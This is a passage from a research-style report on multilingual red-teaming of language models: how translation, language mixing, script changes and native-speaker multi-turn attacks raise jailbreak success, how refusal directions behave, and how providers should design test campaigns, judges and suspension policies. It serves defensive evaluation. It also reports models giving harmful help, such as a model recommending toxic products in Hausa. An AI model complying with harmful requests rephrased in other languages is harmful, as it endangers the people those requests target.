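In the last group, the models refused only 9.8% of harmless requests, so they could still tell many harmful requests from harmless ones. But these languages are short of both ordinary text and refusal examples, and the table doesn't separate their effects.

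Other results show that a language's share of the web doesn't by itself determine how well safeguards work in that language. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) tested larger open models with translated harmful requests. In ten of the languages tested, from Albanian to Chinese, the success rate never exceeded 0.6% for a Qwen model with 27 billion parameters. For Olmo 32B, it ranged from 3.0% in Chinese to 25.8% in Albanian. Amharic has far less text online than Bulgarian, yet Olmo failed less often in Amharic (7.8%) than in Bulgarian (11.9%). How the developer trains a model seems to matter more than how much text a language has.

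Filters have their own training data and can have their own gaps. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes two families of filters that officially cover 17 and 119 languages, but much of their training data is machine-translated English safety data. In independent tests, multilingual filters have performed less well than this coverage suggests.

The best evidence that training data causes the weakness comes from experiments that changed the data. The review by Lemofouet and colleagues describes SEALGuard, a filter trained on harmful prompts in nine languages, some translated and some collected locally in Southeast Asia. It stopped attacks 48% better than Llama Guard. A filter for Singapore got worse when its developers added crudely translated examples to its training data. However, another study in the review got its best results for most low-resource languages by translating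 the text into English and then using an English classifier. Translation may therefore work better on the text a filter checks than on its training data.

Filters that watch an agent's actions can also behave differently depending on the language of the user's request. *Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested four such filters, all developed around English benchmarks. It used requests reworded in English as a control, and found that changing the language had an effect that rewording alone didn't explain.

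The weaknesses of the model and the filters probably overlap, because both lack data in much the same languages. If they were weak in different languages, each could stop attacks that the other missed.

### Harm that the model recognises but doesn't refuse

A model may answer a harmful request in Yoruba because it failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still not refused. Aziz and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases by examining the numbers inside the model.

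While a model reads a request, it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, h. Aziz and colleagues averaged these lists over harmful requests and over harmless ones, in ten high-resource languages. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length one, gives a "harmfulness direction", v. The harmfulness score of a request x is then

$$s(x) = h(x)\cdot v$$

which is higher the further the request lies in that direction. The direction affects behaviour as well as describing it. When Aziz and colleagues removed it from the models' calculations, refusals of harmful requests in high-resource languages fell to nearly zero in one model and below 15% in the other two.

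The same score still separated harmful requests from harmless ones in low-resource languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request had at least an 85% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, even where the model rarely refused. But harmful requests scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. As a simplified example, a model might refuse anything that scores above 6, with harmful requests averaging about 10 in English and harmless ones about 0. If harmful requests in Yoruba average 4 and harmless ones average −2, the two groups are still easy to tell apart, but the model refuses almost nothing.

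If this is the cause, raising the score should bring back the refusals, and it often did. Low-resource languages needed a larger increase, as expected from their lower scores. Aziz and colleagues then built a small classifier to decide when to raise the score, and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. With this method, the models' refusal rate was 54.5 percentage points higher for harmful requests than for harmless ones, on average across six low-resource languages. The difference was 33.6 and 6.8 points with two earlier methods.

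In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) measured how much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests in English remains in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Less than 10% remained in nearly every combination of model and language. The main exception was Swahili in a Llama model, at 27%.

These results are partly compatible, because a difference can be small but consistent enough to separate the two groups. They do conflict over cases such as Amharic in Llama, where Oppong and colleagues got −7%. A negative value means that harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones on average, which doesn't fit with the good separation that Aziz and colleagues found in every language. The two teams used different requests and looked at different layers of the model, and Oppong and colleagues took their direction from English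 alone. Aziz and colleagues make the stronger case because they changed the models' behaviour, while Oppong and colleagues didn't examine any responses. However, Aziz and colleagues tested only small open models, and their results explain missing refusals rather than harmful answers.

### Mixed languages and unfamiliar scripts

Many people mix languages in one message, or type a language in Latin letters because their keyboard makes that easier. Lemofouet and colleagues note that mixing languages is ordinary in conversation in much of Africa. Ifebi and colleagues found that both habits can weaken refusals. Their test set, *Minionese*, contains 385 harmful requests in 18 languages. Each request appears in plain translation, mixed with English, in a different script, and in wording distorted by repeated machine translation.

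With plain translation, the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B was about 8% in the highest-resource languages and over 70% in the lower-resource ones. The success rate for mixing depended less on how much text a language has. Changing the script had the largest effect on languages that don't normally use Latin letters, including some with plenty of training data. When written in Latin letters, Korean requests succeeded 99% of the time on Llama and Chinese requests 97%.

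Ifebi and colleagues propose that plain translation, language mixing and changes of script weaken safeguards through different mechanisms. In plain translation, the model often represents the harm too weakly to trigger a refusal, much as Aziz and colleagues describe. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that mixing languages disrupts how the model identifies the language of the prompt, and that changing the script destroys the representation of harm before it reaches the part of the model that produces refusals.

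The third mechanism casts doubt on the success rates for changed scripts. A model that can't detect that a request is harmful may not have understood it at all, in which case its answer is unlikely to help anyone. Ifebi and colleagues discarded incoherent responses, but they checked only the language, length and characters of the text, so a fluent answer to the wrong question would count as a success.

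One of the results also looks like an error. Scottish Gaelic already uses Latin letters, so converting it to them should change almost nothing, but the success rate on a Qwen model was 90% for plain Gaelic and 0% for the "converted" version. Something probably went wrong in preparing or scoring those requests, and until someone explains the difference, the claim that the script decides the outcome is doubtful.

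### Four quantities in one model

The causes described so far would all raise the attack success rate. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to break that rate into its components with item response theory, which examiners use to separate a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. They tested 16 commercial models from five companies on 315 requests in ten languages. Running each model at up to four sampling settings gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every request ten times in each language, for a total of 1.9 million responses.

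Their formula gives the probability that model j responds safely to request i in language L:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \sigma\big(\alpha_i\,[(\theta_j+\delta_{jL})-(\beta_i+\gamma_L+\tau_{iL})]\big)$$

The function σ turns any number into a probability, so that 0 becomes 50% and 3 becomes about 95%. Four of the quantities carry most of the explanation:

- θ is the model's general ability to respond safely.
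- β is how hard the request is to handle safely in English.
- γ is how much harder the language makes requests in general.
- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular request in one particular language.

(The other two are δ, which lets a model be unusually strong or weak in one language, and α, which describes how sharply a request separates safer models from less safe ones.)

For example, if a model has a θ of 3, a request has a β of 0 and α is 1, the model responds safely in English 95% of the time. If Swahili has a γ of 0.5, the rate in Swahili is 92%. If the request also has a τ of 1.5 in Swahili, the rate falls to 73%. A developer could respond to a high γ with more general training in Swahili, but would need to examine the request itself if τ were high.

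Zhang, Patel and colleagues found that, after allowing for the general effect of each language, 44% of requests were harder in Javanese than in English and 34% were harder in Swahili. In the other seven languages, the share was 17% to 27%. The largest gaps were mostly in requests about physical matters, such as theft and weapons.

Responses were also less consistent in low-resource languages, so a single attempt is least reliable where the gaps tend to be largest. In a simulation where one underlying factor drove the results, that factor accounted for only 24% of the variation with one response per request, because random variation between responses obscured it. With ten responses, it accounted for 73%.

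### Words that change meaning

A bad translation can give a request a high τ. In the test set that Zhang, Patel and colleagues used, "hot-wire a car" had become "warm a car" in one language. Explaining how to warm up a car is harmless, but the request can still look unusually hard to handle safely in that language. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali found at least noticeable problems in 11% of the translations they rated. Bad translations account for some of the extreme cases, but translation quality explained only about 1% of the overall variation in τ.

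A correct translation can also lose part of the meaning. The same speakers examined 30 requests with perfect translations and extreme values of τ, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12 of them. Some mentioned things foreign to the culture, such as the FBI. Others kept their literal meaning but sounded less threatening, or more formal, than in English. Zhang, Patel and colleagues treat culture as a plausible cause of some extreme cases, and 12 examples are too few to support a stronger claim.

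Oppong and colleagues tested the idea more directly by having native speakers rewrite translated requests to fit local ways of speaking, while keeping the harmful intent. In Hausa and Twi, the rewritten requests generally activated the English refusal direction less than the literal translations did, but in Amharic, on a Qwen model, they activated it more. Local wording therefore changes how a model represents a request, but not always in a way that helps the attacker.

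Tests translated from English can't cover harms that are missing from the English originals. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case in which an OpenAI open model, answering in Hausa, recommended toxic local products as safe for people. A tester working from a list of English requests probably wouldn't think to check for this.

### When English is the weaker language

A lack of training in other languages cannot fully explain the differences, because English is not always the safest language. In the study by Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 22 of the 61 configurations were most vulnerable in English. They were all 16 Grok configurations, all four DeepSeek configurations and two of the five Claude configurations. Several configurations can belong to one model, so these aren't 22 separate findings. With one configuration per model, English was the worst language for 6 of 16 models.

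Grok was the clearest case of a model doing worse in English, with an average failure rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Poor comprehension was the obvious possible explanation, so Zhang, Patel and colleagues checked Grok's responses for signs that it hadn't understood. They found them in 2.2% of cases, and correcting for this changed the failure rates by less than one percentage point. They also read 300 pairs of responses from models with this pattern and confirmed that the English responses gave detailed help where those in low-resource languages were short refusals. On a second set of requests, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, including eight GPT configurations that hadn't on the first set.

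The cause is unknown. Grok may be more careful in Bengali, or it may refuse more requests of every kind. Testing harmless requests in both languages would help distinguish these explanations, as it did for Aziz and colleagues. The choice of requests also matters, because a judge model rated 14% of the 315 requests as benign or mostly harmless, and refusing those is little evidence of safety.

Safety also varies by language in models other than Grok. In *LLMs Lost in Translation* (2024), Llama 3.1 responded safely to 55% of English requests in one category about propaganda and to 96.5% of the same requests in German. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) found that English fell between two other languages for Claude 3.5 Haiku, with conversations over several turns succeeding 60.0% of the time in Afrikaans, 52.7% in English and 41.8% in Kiswahili. It attributes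 much of the difference between languages to translation quality, and native speakers generally did better than machine translation.

The formula for refusals and harmful shares shows how one weakness can produce gaps in both directions. Assume that moving from English to another language lowers a model's refusal rate by ten points and halves the harmful share of its other responses, from 80% to 40%:

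| | Refusal rate in English | ASR in English | ASR in the other language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful model | 99% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Lax model | 50% | 40% | 24% |

The careful model looks worse outside English because it refuses less often, while the lax model looks better because its answers are less useful. This could explain some of the reversals in models with a poor grasp of the language. It doesn't explain the results for Grok, which refused more often, or for Llama in German, a language it handles well.

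### Requests that were safe in English

One way to isolate the effect of language is to take the requests that a model handles safely in English and count how many it handles unsafely in other languages. Welo Data's *Global Security Blind Spots* compares English with low-resource languages using harmful prompts in 79 languages, an unusually large number. According to a press release carried by CIO Dive (2025), prompts that get a safe response in English often get an unsafe one in another language. Welo Data sells data and testing services to AI developers, and its public summary gives no failure rates, so the finding is better evidence that safeguards weaken in other languages than of how much they weaken.

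The comparison depends on knowing which requests the assistant reliably refuses in English, but a single attempt will usually label a request as safe even if it succeeds 30% of the time. If the tester then tries that request in Swahili and it succeeds, the language appears to be the cause, even if the success rate is also 30% in Swahili. Choosing requests because they had a low success rate in English therefore tends to make other languages look worse.

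Testing many languages can also make translation look more effective than it is, because each language is another attempt. A request with a 1% chance of success in every language, including English, has a 55% chance of succeeding in at least one of 79 languages. Sending it 79 times in English would give the same chance, so claims that translation works as a jailbreak need a control with the same number of English attempts. Extra attempts alone can't explain the 79% success rate reported in 2023, because the English rate was below 1%.

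The choice of rule can also reorder models. Three invented models each receive the same 100 requests:

- "Leaky" always answers 20 of them in both languages. It always refuses the other 80 in English, but answers each of them 5% of the time in Swahili.
- "English-trained" always refuses in English and answers every request 10% of the time in Swahili.
- "Erratic" answers half of the requests 30% of the time in either language, and never answers the other half.

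These are their expected failure rates in Swahili, depending on which requests the tester includes:

| | All requests | Refused once in English | Refused ten times in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky | 24% | 5% | 5% |
| English-trained | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Erratic | 15% | 12% | 0.8% |

Each model ranks first under one rule, second under another and last under the third, although the models are the same. Leaky's result improves when the tester drops the requests that the model answers in English. Erratic has no language gap, but it looks worst in the middle column because the tester labels many of its unstable requests as safe after one English attempt.

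The first column suits a company choosing a model for Swahili speakers, who will send all kinds of requests. The third comes closest to showing the effect of changing the language, but it still compares the models on different requests. Each model has its own list of refusals, and one that refuses more in English has more of the difficult requests on its list. A tester can avoid this by keeping every request, making the same number of attempts at each in both languages, and comparing success rates request by request. The average gap would then be zero for Erratic, four percentage points for Leaky and ten for English-trained.

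## Running a test campaign in every language served

Published studies can't show which languages a provider's own assistant is weak in, because the pattern differs so much between models. The provider has to test the assistant with the safeguards its users get. This requires suitable requests in each language, people who can attack the assistant and judge its responses in that language, and a plan for using a limited number of attempts.

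### Choosing the languages

The provider's usage records show which languages people write in, and official lists of supported languages are a poor substitute. Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, studied five leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and found no complete list for any of them. They describe such models as products of "incidental multilingualism", meaning they picked up most of their languages as a side effect of training on web text.

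Asking the model which languages it supports doesn't work either. Mukherjee and colleagues asked each model this question in 20 wordings. Llama 4 Maverick listed between one and 183 languages, depending on the wording. After they removed the languages in which it couldn't write a sentence, only English remained in all 20 lists.

The models also rarely declined to work in a language they handled badly. Mukherjee and colleagues gave them writing, translation and programming tasks in 203 languages and allowed them to refuse. The models typically refused fewer than 6% of the tasks, and they gave wrong answers much more often than they refused. A provider should therefore expect its assistant to answer in almost any language, and should test the languages people use whether or not it officially supports them.

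Mukherjee and colleagues would prefer models to refuse when they can't reliably support a language. That would shorten the list of languages to test, but it would also take a partly useful service away from some speakers. It is also hard to decide which languages a model supports well enough. A model that is good at Spanish and Portuguese may understand Mirandese, a related language, without being able to write it well.

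Usage alone isn't enough to set testing priorities, because attackers can choose a language that hardly any customers use. In *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, recommends also considering regional threats, the variety of scripts and language families, and how little training data a language has. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The Forum suggests full coverage for priority languages, basic coverage for others, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource languages. For jailbreak tests, it recommends a broader selection of languages.

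### Translating, adapting and writing requests

A campaign needs a shared set of requests in every language, because otherwise a difference between two languages could come from the requests. It also needs requests written for each language, because a translated list leaves out harms that its English-speaking authors didn't think of. The provider should report results for the two sets separately, since only the shared set allows a fair comparison between languages.

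Even the shared set needs more than literal translation. The joint test that Vij and colleagues describe required more than 6,000 newly translated prompts, covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Machine translation into Cantonese repeatedly lapsed into Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct it heavily. One prompt concerned the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*. The Canadian institute judged the Cantonese responses by the standards of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, where that copyright had expired, so even a perfect translation of the prompt would not have tested a violation.

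A provider can catch many such errors by showing each translated request to a native speaker who hasn't seen the English. That person writes down what the request asks for and whether an assistant should refuse it. If the answer doesn't match the original intent, the translation needs rewriting.

Automatic checks are cheaper but can distort the test set. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages*, by Marx and Dunaiski, translated prompts into four African languages and back into English, then scored how closely the results matched the originals. It kept only prompts that scored well above average on three measures, which left 55 of 537 multi-turn conversations. This filter removed bad translations, but it probably also favoured simple text that is easy to translate.

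Test requests about weapons or computer attacks need extra care. The Frontier Model Forum warns that dangerous details can leak through translators, online translation services and labelling platforms, and that export-control laws may limit who can read the material. The people who write and grade these requests need to know both the subject and the language. Few people know both, so a provider may have to cover fewer languages in these areas than in others.

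### Dialects, mixed languages and comprehension

The test should include the ways people really write, such as dialects, local spellings and messages that mix languages. Usage records can show how common each is. Without such tests, a provider might assume that English safeguards cover Nigerian Pidgin, because this creole shares much of its vocabulary with English and its speakers often switch between it and other languages.

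*Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* tested that assumption with 400 harmful requests in English, Nigerian Pidgin and Yoruba. It adapted 172 of them from existing English test sets, for example by substituting Nigerian institutions and ethnic groups. The other 228 were new and covered subjects such as political misinformation on WhatsApp in Nigeria. Six models received each request once in each language, at temperature 0. Two native speakers per language scored the responses, and a third person settled disagreements.

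The published rates come from a 30% sample, or about 120 responses for each model in each language:

| Model | ASR in English | ASR in Pidgin | ASR in Yoruba | Yoruba requests understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 18% | 23% | 41% | 72% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 31% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 48% | 25% | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 46% | 11% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 12% | 6% | 92% |
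| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 28% | 1% | 8% |

Four of the six models did worse in Pidgin than in English. Qwen3 32B understood 87% of the Pidgin requests, and attacks on it succeeded about twice as often in Pidgin as in English. Among Pidgin requests across all six models, those for cultural stereotypes and discriminatory content succeeded most often, at 44%.

The Yoruba results show why a campaign should measure comprehension as well as harm. Qwen3 32B looks almost perfectly safe because it gave harmful help only 1% of the time, but it understood only 8% of the requests. Gemini 2.0 Flash understood 92% and gave harmful help 6% of the time, which is much better evidence of a working safeguard. Aya 101 and Llama 3.1 8B refused none of the Yoruba requests, so refusals can't explain why attacks on them succeeded less often in Yoruba than in English.

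The comprehension scores are rough. Raters judged that GPT-4o Mini understood 50% of the English requests, a smaller share than in Yoruba. But the model also refused 47% of the English requests, so the raters may have counted many refusals as failures to understand. They also marked more of Llama 3.1 8B's Yoruba responses as harmful (11%) than as showing understanding (8%). A provider that copies this design should ask raters to record refusal, comprehension and harm separately, and tell them how to score a short refusal that doesn't show whether the model understood.

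### Native speakers as attackers

A fixed list of translated messages can't respond to what the assistant says. Marx and Dunaiski measured how much native speakers could add. They first ran the 55 translated conversations automatically on seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Native speakers then improved the opening messages and continued the conversations themselves, with up to ten messages each. The average success rate rose from 59.8% to 75.8%, but the gain varied widely by language:

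| Language | Automated | Native speakers | Range between testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% to 93.8% |
| Afrikaans | 69.4% | 89.4% | 86.7% to 91.0% |
| Kiswahili (Swahili) | 62.3% | 63.3% | one tester |
| isiZulu | 49.1% | 61.7% | 29.2% to 78.8% |
| isiXhosa | 45.7% | 58.0% | 36.7% to 74.1% |

Marx and Dunaiski conclude that poor translation had held back the automated attacks in isiZulu and isiXhosa. Those conversations did produce more unrelated or nonsensical responses, which is some evidence for this. But the success rate also rose by 15 percentage points in English, which needed no translation, and that was more than in isiZulu or isiXhosa. Much of the gain may therefore have come from testers adapting to the responses.

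The automated rates cover all seven models, while the native speakers attacked only GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok. Because they did not attack Claude 3.5 Haiku, the most resistant model overall, their rates would probably have been higher even without better attacks. The average rises by 16 points, but it includes English and gives some languages more weight than others. A plain average of the four African languages rises by 11.5 points, from 56.6% to 68.1%.

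The differences between testers matter most when planning a campaign. One isiZulu speaker succeeded 29% of the time and another 79%, a wider gap than between any two languages in the table. A provider that hired only the first would have concluded that the models were fairly safe in isiZulu. Native speakers had no apparent advantage in Kiswahili, but that result comes from one person, who succeeded in 19 of 30 conversations. The exact 95% interval for that rate is 44% to 80%, so native speakers could easily have a large advantage that this test was too small to show.

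Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran a larger exercise in January 2026. As IMDA (2026) reports, more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to make seven simulated applications reveal hidden information, first set up in English and then in a regional language. These are the shares of attempts that succeeded:

| Type of attack | English | Regional languages |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding the intent in the choice of language or phrasing | 48.2% | 58.9% |
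| Changing the spelling or encoding | 21.6% | 52.5% |
| Appealing to authority or social norms | 37.6% | 26.3% |
| Presenting the request as part of another task | 46.3% | 47.3% |

The regional languages were clearly weaker than English against two types of attack but stronger against appeals to authority, so a campaign that used only such appeals would have found English to be the weak language. Testers also can't safely assume that results from one regional language apply to its neighbours. The approach that succeeded in Vietnamese didn't work as well on applications in other languages, such as Malay.

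IMDA also describes a prompt that worked on the first attempt in Khmer but took 58 attempts in English. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because with so many testers and challenges, a few large gaps would appear by chance even if attacks were equally likely to work in both languages.

In an earlier challenge, in November 2024, 54 experts from nine countries looked for cultural bias in four models during ordinary use. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), 69.4% of the successes were in regional languages and 30.6% in English. These percentages aren't success rates, which also depend on how many attempts the testers made. If they had made about 2.3 times as many attempts in regional languages as in English, the two rates would have been equal. Trained annotators also accepted only 1,335 of the 2,209 responses that testers had submitted,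 so testers shouldn't have the final say on their own successes.

### Attempts, judges and records

Each request should get the same number of attempts in every language, because otherwise a language with more attempts will tend to look weaker. IMDA saw identical prompts leak data on one run but not on another, and it advises developers not to treat a single refusal as evidence of security. Ten attempts are far better than one but still miss a lot, since a request that succeeds 5% of the time has only a 40% chance of succeeding at least once in ten.

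Vij and colleagues based their results on one run per language, after repeated runs in English and Japanese had looked consistent enough. That may be reasonable for estimating an average success rate. But the average can stay the same while different requests succeed on each run, so similar averages don't show that a refused request would be refused again. The researchers recommend multiple runs in every language for future tests.

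Their results also show why the judge model needs to be checked separately in each language. Human raters found the share of acceptable responses in every language to be within about 10 to 15% of the English figure. But the judge model and the human raters disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin. In Japanese, a provider that relied on the judge model alone could miss a language gap as large as any in the study, or report one that doesn't exist.

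Judging agents is even harder. The UK AI Security Institute's *International joint testing exercise* describes a later test by the same international network, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages in which agents could leak sensitive information or assist fraud. Two judge models disagreed with people in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient than people in most languages. The agents behaved safely in about 40% of the English tasks, slightly more often than in the other languages overall, though they did worse in English in some categories. The best results in the network's earlier conversational tests had reached about 99%. The tasks and models differed, but a provider shouldn't use good results from a chat assistant as evidence that an agent is safe.

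Suppose two native speakers each label 100 responses per language, including some that the judge flagged and some that it didn't. For 12 languages, that makes 2,400 labels. If the judge is wrong about 5 of 100 randomly chosen responses in a language, its true error rate in that language could be from 1.6% to 11.3%. That is precise enough to identify a very poor judge, but not to show whether its error rates in two languages differ by a few percentage points.

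The log should keep every attempt, including the failures. For each one, it should record:

- the full input and response, with the language of each
- the model version, system prompt and temperature
- which safeguards were on, and which one acted
- the verdicts of the judge and of any human rater

With these records, the provider can apply a better judge later without repeating the attacks. It can also see whether a filter or the model stopped an attack. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing the model and the finished product separately because a weakness in a filter needs a different fix from one in the model.

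### Twelve languages on a budget

A campaign with 12 languages, 100 requests and 10 attempts at each produces 12,000 responses to judge. If two people each spend a minute on every response, judging takes 400 hours of work. The result for a single language still rests on only 100 requests. If 10 of them succeed at least once, the exact interval for the ASR@10 runs from 4.9% to 17.6%.

A two-stage plan reduces the work. The provider first makes a few attempts at every request in every language. It then completes all ten attempts only in the languages where an attack succeeded. This table assumes that four languages go on to the second stage. The last column gives the chance that the first stage finds nothing in a language where every request has a 1% chance of success per attempt:

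| First stage | Total responses | Saving | Chance of missing the weak language |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attempt per request | 4,800 | 60% | 37% |
| 2 attempts per request | 5,600 | 53% | 13% |
| 3 attempts per request | 6,400 | 47% | 5% |
| All 10 attempts | 12,000 | none | 0.004% |

The plan with the fewest attempts would miss this language more than a third of the time, although the language's ASR@10 is about 10% and its ASR@100 is 63%. A first stage with few attempts per request is good at finding requests that nearly always succeed, since one attempt at each is usually enough, but it is much worse at finding weaknesses that only a persistent attacker would reach. Three attempts per request seem a sensible compromise, because they still save almost half the work.

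False alarms can eliminate the saving. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of responses, a language in which the assistant always responds safely still has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm in 300 attempts. Nearly all 12 languages would then go on to the second stage. People should therefore check the flagged responses before the provider decides where to spend the remaining attempts.

In the second stage, the extra attempts should go to the requests that the assistant has refused so far. More attempts at requests that have already succeeded can't change the ASR@10 and are useful only for finding out how reliably an attack works. The provider should also complete all ten attempts in English, for comparison, and in any language where a failure would be especially harmful.

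A random check can show what the first stage misses. If the provider picks two of the eight languages without a success and completes all ten attempts there, a plan with three initial attempts grows from 6,400 to 7,800 responses, still 35% fewer than making all ten attempts in every language. The check has only a one in four chance of including a particular weak language, but a success in either of the two would be a good reason to test the other six more thoroughly.

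Two-stage results need careful labelling because the provider can report an ASR@3 for all 12 languages, but an ASR@10 only for those with ten attempts. Ranking the two figures together would make the languages with an ASR@10 look worse simply because they had more attempts. Even the single-attempt rate can mislead, since some languages reach the second stage through bad luck. An estimate from the later attempts alone avoids this bias.

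### Testing again after a change

A new model, system prompt or filter can change the results in any language, so the provider should repeat the first stage in every language. A fix tested only in English may do nothing in Korean, or may make the assistant refuse harmless Korean requests. Including some harmless requests in each language would reveal such refusals.

Requests that succeeded before need more attempts than the rest. Suppose a request succeeded once in ten attempts before a repair and fails ten times in a row after it. If its chance of success is still 10%, ten straight failures would happen 35% of the time, so the repair may have had no effect. It takes 29 failures in a row to bring that probability below 5%.

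Developers may train the assistant on the requests that exposed a weakness, so the provider should withhold some requests from the people who train the model and regularly replace those requests with new ones. Translating an old English test is not enough, because the Frontier Model Forum warns that if the English version has leaked into the training data, the translation may be compromised too.

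### Reporting results by language

Developers describe how they tested a model in its system card, but those tests can cover few languages. Anthropic ran its standard tests of Claude Mythos Preview in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, and found minimal differences between them. Aziz and colleagues found that open models refused least often in the languages with the least text online, and none of these seven is in that group. The result is reassuring for speakers of the seven languages, but it is weak evidence about how the model behaves in Yoruba or Khmer.

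Overall results are even harder to apply to one language. Anthropic reports that the later Claude Mythos 5.1 handled single-message harmful requests somewhat worse than other recent Claude models, and that Claude Opus 5's rate of harmless responses to such requests remained high. An operator with many Swahili-speaking customers would still need to know whether the tests included Swahili and how the model did in it.

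Official expectations on languages are still general. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments of February 2026 recognise the need for evaluations in under-represented languages. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* argues that policymakers should go further and make safety assessment in local languages a condition of deploying AI in Nigeria. For statistics, the NIST draft guide described earlier recommends confidence intervals or standard errors.

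A usable report starts with the exact version of the assistant and the safeguards that were on, because the results apply only to that combination. The published results of the joint tests don't show which model produced each result. That was reasonable for a study of methods, but companies can't use the results to choose between the models. The report should also state the number of requests and attempts in each language, who wrote or translated the requests, and how often the judge disagreed with native speakers.

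Testers should then report the success rate for each language, with its interval. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends separate results for each dialect, script, type of harm and method of attack, and a record of how often the raters disagreed. IMDA published its regional success rates by type of attack but averaged them across all the countries, which can hide a language with almost no protection.

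The provider should report the result for the worst language alongside the average. If the ASR@10 is 4% in eleven languages and 40% in the twelfth, the average is only 7%. Weighting the languages by use could hide the problem further. If 1% of users write in the twelfth language, the weighted average is 4.4%, even though its speakers get far less protection and an attacker can choose to write in it. Some language will always have the worst result, partly by chance, so the provider should confirm that result with new requests before publishing it.

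## What a provider can do about repeated attempts

A company that runs an assistant could object, with some justification, that ASR@k exaggerates the danger. The measure assumes that the attacker gets all k attempts, but the company can notice a run of refusals, slow the user down, suspend the account or repair the weakness. A simple model shows how much difference suspension makes.

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p and that each failed attempt leads to suspension with probability b. An attempt can then end in success, with probability p, or in suspension, with probability b(1 − p). Otherwise the attacker is back at the start with the account still open. Only success and suspension end the race, so the chance that success comes first is

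$$\frac{p}{p+b(1-p)}$$

With a p of 1% and a b of 5%, this is about 17%. Without suspension, an attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and would almost certainly succeed eventually. Suspension therefore helps a lot if the attacker has only one account. With ten accounts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − 0.17)<sup>10</sup>, or about 84%.

| Chance of suspension per failed attempt (b) | One account, p = 1% | Ten accounts, p = 1% | One account, p = 0.1% | Ten accounts, p = 0.1% |
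|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 99.9% | 9% | 61% |
| 5% | 17% | 84% | 2% | 18% |
| 20% | 5% | 39% | 0.5% | 5% |

When p is small, the attacker's chance of succeeding before suspension depends almost entirely on the ratio of p to b. A filter that makes success ten times rarer helps about as much as a tenfold increase in the chance of suspension. Suspension does little against an attack that often works. If p is 30% and b is 5%, the attacker succeeds before being suspended 90% of the time.

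For a set of different requests, a provider has to apply the formula to each request and then average the results. The three invented assistants have the same ASR@1, but with a b of 5% and one account per request, the expected success rate is 17% on Even, about 9% on Mixed and 1% on All-or-nothing.

### New accounts and late suspensions

The model treats the number of accounts as fixed, but an attacker can open another one after each suspension. Let s be the chance of success with one account, and c the chance that the provider recognises the attacker after a suspension and keeps them out permanently. The same formula then gives the attacker's chance of eventual success, with s in place of p and c in place of b. If s is 17%, the attacker eventually succeeds 29% of the time when c is 50%, and 67% of the time when c is 10%.

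Recognising the same person across accounts is hard because a new email address or payment card can hide the link between them. A stricter identity check would raise c, but providers may not have one ready. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

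Suspension can also come too late. If a provider reviews conversations only once a day, an attacker could make 100 or more attempts before anyone looks. The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* describes a case of late suspension. Hundreds of users asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after a model upgrade, and experts who examined some of the conversations judged the information dangerously accurate. OpenAI banned the accounts, but only after ChatGPT had answered.

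Suspending accounts is also less effective when attackers share jailbreaks. One person may lose many accounts while looking for a jailbreak that works 30% of the time, but everyone who copies it has that 30% chance from their first attempt and will usually succeed before being suspended.

The language of an attack affects both p and b. In languages where refusals and filters are weak, p is higher, and the provider probably also detects fewer of the failed attempts, which lowers b. If p were 3% and b were 1% in such a language, one account would be enough 76% of the time, compared with 17% in the original example.

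Account rules are less useful against prompt injection, because the account belongs to the victim. Nobody can suspend someone who runs a downloaded model on their own computer, so b is zero for open-weight models.

### Four covert tests

In spring 2026, GAO covertly tested repeated attempts on four complete products, each with its usual filters and account rules. It released the results on 18 November 2026.

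After consulting experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bombing meant to cause mass casualties and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It identified the four most-used platforms as of April 2026 (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) and randomly assigned two to each scenario. GAO calls them Platforms A to D and doesn't reveal which is which.

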